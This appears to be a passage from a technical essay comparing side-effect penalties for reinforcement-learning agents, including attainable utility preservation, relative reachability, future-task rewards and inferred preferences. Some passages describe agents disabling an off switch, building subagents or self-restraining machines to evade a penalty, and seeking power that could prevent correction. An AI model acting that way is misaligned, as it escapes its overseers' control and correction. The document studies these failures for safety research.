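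New features can reproduce an old reward with little error and still lose an important penalty. Suppose the old reward gives half a point for a lit lamp and half a point for an intact vase. The lamp is on in half of the frames, and the vase is broken in 1 percent of them. If the new encoder records the lamp perfectly but omits the vase, the best map from its features to the old reward still explains 96 percent of the variance, but the penalty for breaking the vase falls from 4.5 to 0.

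A limit on the largest error would be more useful than the average. If the mapped reward is never more than ε away from the old one in any state, optimal values change by at most ε/(1−γ), so each gap in Q-values changes by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.97, an ε of 0.01 can change a gap by up to 0.65. In the vase example, ε is about half a point, so the limit is far too loose to rule out the loss.

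The map's worst errors are more likely to matter because the auxiliary agent learns to seek high mapped reward, so it will tend to find scenes where the map gives too much. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) studies this problem for learned rewards in general. It proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees good behaviour, but that a reward model with low error on its data can still lead to a very poor policy, mainly because training takes the agent to situations the data didn't cover.

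Designers could look for such errors by adding frames in which the robot has broken vases, flooded floors or destroyed batteries, and comparing the old and new penalties for those actions. This would have exposed the missing vase at once. But it requires listing what the robot should not do, which AUP is meant to make unnecessary.

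## Other ways to choose the auxiliary goals

A goal built from an encoder's features reflects only what those features record or depend on, and designers have to test it again whenever the encoder changes. Researchers have proposed several penalties that rely less on an encoder or don't use one. Each covers some influence that the SafeLife features could miss, but requires either extra computing time or information that people have to supply.

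### The agent's own task as the only goal

In 2020 Turner proposed replacing the auxiliary set with the task reward itself, which removes the encoder. Turner argued that auxiliary goals are only a stand-in for power, and that a capable agent might find ways around them. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, for example, the agent could build a machine that monitors it and, whenever it starts to pursue that goal, keeps its chance of survival at the original level. The agent could then gain any amount of power over people without changing its auxiliary value. Turner argued that this trick fails if the penalty uses the task reward, because the machine would then have to limit the agent's ability to do its own task.

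The proposed penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)],\,0\big)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

where R is the task reward, s_a is the state after the action and s_∅ is the state after waiting. It compares only the values of the resulting states, so the agent can collect an immediate reward without a penalty. It counts gains but not losses. Dividing by the cost of waiting one step keeps small gains from disappearing when the agent is already very capable. In the Correction gridworld, the one-step version of AUP disabled the off switch at any λ up to 1, and the new version did so only up to 0.125.

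This penalty can count gains that no camera would record, such as money, as long as they help with the task. It also takes little compute, because the agent needs a Q-function only for its own reward. But it doesn't penalize damage that doesn't help with the task. Suppose a robot's only reward is 1 for reaching a door, and a vase stands on the straight path. Each step closer to the door multiplies the value of the robot's state by 1/γ, while waiting leaves it unchanged. The penalty is λ/γ for every step closer except the last, which has none because the episode ends there. Walking around the vase takes one more such step than walking through it, so the penalty makes the detour slightly worse.

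Krakovna objected that this version can't avoid side effects even in principle, and expected the agent either to do nothing or to maximize its reward, depending on λ. In SafeLife, the task reward had already failed to reduce damage under the older formula. Shah raised a related doubt in the Alignment Newsletter. In Turner's theory, an event has an impact when it changes what an agent expects to attain, but an optimal agent in a deterministic world already knows how its plan will turn out, so following the plan doesn't change its expectations. For example, the robot's penalty is λ/γ for every step along the best path, whether the step crosses a room or seizes a factory.

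Armstrong found a loophole that changing the auxiliary goal doesn't close. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so an agent could build a second agent to pursue its task and then do nothing. It can also avoid a penalty while building. The agent could program the second agent to hold them both back for one turn if it is ready on schedule, and to start at once if it is ready a turn late, so that working and pausing lead to the same expected reward at every step. Turner largely agreed that AUP is vulnerable to agents that restrict their own future actions, but still gave a 65 percent chance that the task reward is a better choice than other goals for superhuman AI. According to the Alignment Newsletter, an agent could also build subagents under relative reachability, but they would not undermine that penalty.

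### A goal for every state

Relative reachability replaces the learned features with every state in the description of the world. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the best policy takes to get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y}\max\big(\text{reach}(s_\varnothing,y)-\text{reach}(s_a,y),\,0\big)$$

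If the agent can visit each state only once per episode, relative reachability is a version of AUP that has one auxiliary goal per state and penalizes only losses in the ability to reach those states. Because every state has its own goal, the penalty also covers changes that an encoder would discard, provided the state description records them.

To see the difference, suppose the lamp can be on, off or without a working battery, and the vase can be intact or broken, which makes six states. The lamp is off and the vase is intact, every possible change takes one step, and γ is 0.9. The two penalties have different scales, so actions can be compared only within a column of the table.

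| Action | AUP with only the lamp feature | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Light the lamp | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Destroy the battery | 8.1 | 0.60 |
| Break the vase | 0 | 0.47 |

Relative reachability penalizes breaking the vase about fifteen times as much as lighting the lamp, without anyone having to specify that the vase matters. But states that differ only in the pattern of the vase's shards can dominate the average it takes over states, as they did with random rewards.

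The exact calculation requires computing how reachable every state is from every other. A world with a billion states has 10^18 such pairs, and SafeLife has billions of states. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact version is impractical beyond gridworlds and suggest using a set of representative states or giving more weight to states that people value.

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the simpler idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. Their agent earns extra reward for remaining able to complete an unknown future task, which is to reach a randomly chosen state. On its own, this reward encourages interference. In a restaurant with a conveyor belt, the agent took a sushi dish off the belt before a person could eat it, because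 eating it would have made any future task involving the dish impossible.

To prevent this, the 2020 method imagines a reference agent that has done nothing since the start of the episode. The real agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the reference agent could complete it too. In a deterministic world, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Starting from the beginning of the episode also accounts for an effect that AUP's step-by-step comparison misses. Suppose the agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the step-by-step comparison gives it no reason to close the door. The reference agent never opened the door, so its vase is intact, and the real agent would lose credit for future tasks that need the vase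 if it let its own vase break.

To scale the method up, the researchers trained one network to estimate the value of any current state for any goal state. The network compresses each state into five numbers and combines the two lists into a single estimate. They drew the goals ten at a time from a store of 100 states the agent had already visited. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode.

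| World | No extra reward | Future-task reward, exact | Future-task reward, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi dish on a belt | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Vase on the path | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box that can get stuck | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | Out of memory | 1.04 |

The network is also an encoder, but it learns to predict which states the agent can still reach instead of how a picture looks. Breaking a vase makes every goal with an intact vase unreachable, however few pixels the vase covers, so this training is more likely to preserve information about small things that matter. The network removed about two thirds of the damage in the largest world, where the exact method could not run. However, the evidence comes only from tiny gridworlds, and since the goals are states the agent has visited, the network would still learn little about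 situations the agent never reached.

### A distribution of plausible goals

Random states are a crude guess at what people will want next. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) lets designers state a better guess as a probability distribution 𝒟 over plausible true reward functions. The paper models the situation as a game in which a person knows the true reward function and reveals it to the agent at some later time. Until then, the best policy balances the average reward under 𝒟 against power, meaning the agent's average ability to pursue the goals in 𝒟 once it learns which one is right.

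If the person reveals the goal with a fixed probability p at each step, the agent can treat the problem as ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,M(s) + p\,W(s)$$

and a discount factor of (1−p)γ. Here M(s) is the average reward for being in state s over the goals in 𝒟, and W(s) is the average optimal value of s over the same goals. Future-task rewards are approximately the special case in which each plausible goal is to reach one particular state.

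When the formula is rewritten as a penalty, λ equals p/(1−p), the odds that the agent learns the true goal at a given step. If SafeLife met the theorem's conditions, the λ of 0.1 used there would suit an agent whose designers expect to correct it after about eleven steps. The paper states that λ grows without limit as p approaches 0, but in the formula λ approaches 0. This is consistent with the paper's theorem, which implies that an agent nobody will ever correct has no reason to preserve other options.

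Designers who think people may care about the vase can include a goal that rewards an intact vase, without finding a feature for it. They weight that goal in the average by the probability they give it. At 10 percent, the earlier gap of 9 for breaking the vase adds 0.9 to the loss. The widow's bath water could get a weight in the same way, although hardly any random goal depends on it. But somebody has to think of these goals and judge how likely they are, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this distribution over goals is hard to specify. They hope that existing penalties work reasonably well whatever the true distribution is.

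To test this, the researchers trained AUP agents with twenty random auxiliary goals in two of the gridworlds. They scored each agent on its reward for ten steps under a hidden goal, plus the best it could do for that goal afterwards. In the crate-pushing world, AUP outscored an agent without a penalty on 78 percent of 1,000 random hidden goals. In the world with the pacing human, it did so on only 49 percent, with a median difference close to zero, and the researchers don't know why the two worlds differ. When the hidden goal was the designers' intended one, AUP scored much higher than the agent without a penalty in both worlds. These results are evidence about random auxiliary goals, but they don't test an agent whose auxiliary goals come from a considered distribution. Finding optimal values for each hidden goal required exact solvers, which can't handle a world the size of SafeLife.

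The game also assumes that the person can always reveal the goal. In a real setting, an agent that seeks power to be ready for correction might prevent people from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach it. The game's reward encourages such gains in power, which AUP discourages by penalizing the absolute value of changes in attainable utility.

### Preferences inferred from the state of the world

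People leave evidence of what they want in the places where they live. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that finds an intact vase in the middle of a room where Alice has been walking. Few of the routes she could have taken would have left the vase intact, so she would probably have broken it if she hadn't cared about it. The robot can therefore infer that she did care.

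As in SafeLife, the reward is a weighted sum of features, but the algorithm infers the weights instead of drawing them at random. It considers every history that could have led to the present state, assuming that Alice mostly chose actions that served her preferences. It then adjusts the weights to make the present state as likely as possible. The robot maximizes the inferred reward together with its task reward.

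Because the inferred weights have meaningful signs, the robot can make changes that people want as well as avoid ones they don't. In one world, a toy train stops unless somebody puts in a new battery, and the robot's task reward doesn't include the train. A penalty for lost reachability discouraged the robot from using up the battery, while the inferred reward led it to deliver the battery. The method can also count harms that leave the robot's own abilities unchanged. For example, if a feature records whether a house is dry, and Alice has worked to keep it dry, flooding the house would lower the inferred reward even if the robot never needed the house.

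The method gives weight only to preferences that people's past behaviour reveals. When the vase stood where Alice would never have walked, the algorithm gave it a weight close to zero and the robot broke it. This failure disappeared when the algorithm wasn't given her starting position, because some of the possible routes then passed the vase. Shah and colleagues also point out that the algorithm wouldn't infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because its presence isn't a result of their efforts. The version they tested needed hand-written features and a complete model of how the world works, which limited it to gridworlds.

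The later version, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), brings back the encoder, using a variational autoencoder to learn the features. Other networks learn to predict the action and state that came before a given state, which lets the algorithm simulate possible pasts. It compares the features along these pasts with the features that a person with the currently inferred preferences would produce from the same starting points, then adjusts the reward weights to reduce the difference. Lindner and colleagues kept the reward as a weighted sum of features because a network that learned its own features from one observed state might just learn to reward that state.

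The tests used simulated bodies that have to balance or run. Given ten states from a two-legged "cheetah" trained to run forwards, the method produced a policy that scored 6,917, while the policy that generated those states scored 13,236. Given a single state, the method learned to balance the cheetah on one leg fairly well, though the cheetah sometimes fell over.

The encoders had familiar weaknesses here too. In a pendulum task, the pendulum fell so quickly under random play that the backwards model never learned what a balanced pendulum looked like, so the researchers had to add examples from an expert. Even then, the method scored 335 out of 1,000. In the gridworlds, they went back to handwritten features, because nothing about a door's location would lead an autoencoder to treat it as important. The method also takes more computing than ordinary imitation, and errors in the backwards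 model limited it to simulating about ten steps into the past. It assumes that one person produced the state of the world, so it would misinterpret a room that several people had arranged in conflict or compromise. Lindner and colleagues say that the method could help agents avoid side effects, but their deep-learning experiments measured how well it reproduced behaviour.

### Comparing codes without Q-values

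Lindner and colleagues also tried a shortcut that skips the simulated past and rewards the agent for keeping its code similar to the average code of the observed states. On backwards running with ten observed states, the shortcut scored 12,829, compared with 7,917 for the full method. On the pendulum it scored 3 out of 1,000. A penalty for moving away from a given code is simple to compute and sometimes effective, but its success depends on whether one code describes what people want.

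Shah and colleagues had tested the same idea as a side effect penalty, using the distance between the current and starting features. The robot spared the vase, even the far-away one that their own method broke. But it immediately broke a toy train that was moving around its track, because a broken train stays in one place.

The forum commenter's proposal for SafeLife avoids that problem by simulating inaction twice, once after the action and once after the no-op, and comparing the final codes. The train moves in both simulations, so its movement cancels out. This comparison can count changes that Q-values miss, such as the accident that turned five objects into three when the rewarded count was four. Flipping a feature's sign also doesn't change the penalty, because a fall counts as much as a rise.

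However, this comparison no longer protects the lamp's battery. If the lamp is unlit, it stays dark in both simulations even if the agent destroys the battery, so the penalty for destroying it falls from 8.1 to 0. Lighting the lamp would still change the code. In SafeLife, the comparison would probably also penalize ordinary movement, because the window follows the agent and standing still doesn't return the window to its earlier position. Q-values change little after such moves because the agent can step back. Designers could skip the million steps of auxiliary training but would need a model of the world to run the simulations, and the comparison would still miss anything that the encoder drops.

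### Scores from evaluators

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's form but replace each Q-value with a score from any evaluator, such as a language model's rating of an action. They want weaker evaluators to be able to restrain a stronger agent while the rate of bad outcomes stays close to a target that the designers choose. After each step, a controller raises λ if the outcome was bad and lowers it a little if not. They tested this on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures about moral choices, with a small language model rating each option separately for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, the agent's violation rate was 21.5 percent without a penalty and 10.9 percent with a target of 10 percent, while its average reward fell from 54 to 49. In the other game, the same target reduced the rate from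 30 to 8.2 percent, and the agent kept 76 percent of its reward. Such ratings can penalize a lie or a broken promise, which may happen without changing an image of the environment or the agent's abilities. But they cover only what the evaluators look for and recognize, and if every evaluator gives a harmful action the same score as the default action, the penalty is zero at any λ. The controller also needs to know whether each outcome was bad, and in these tests that information came from another language model. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.
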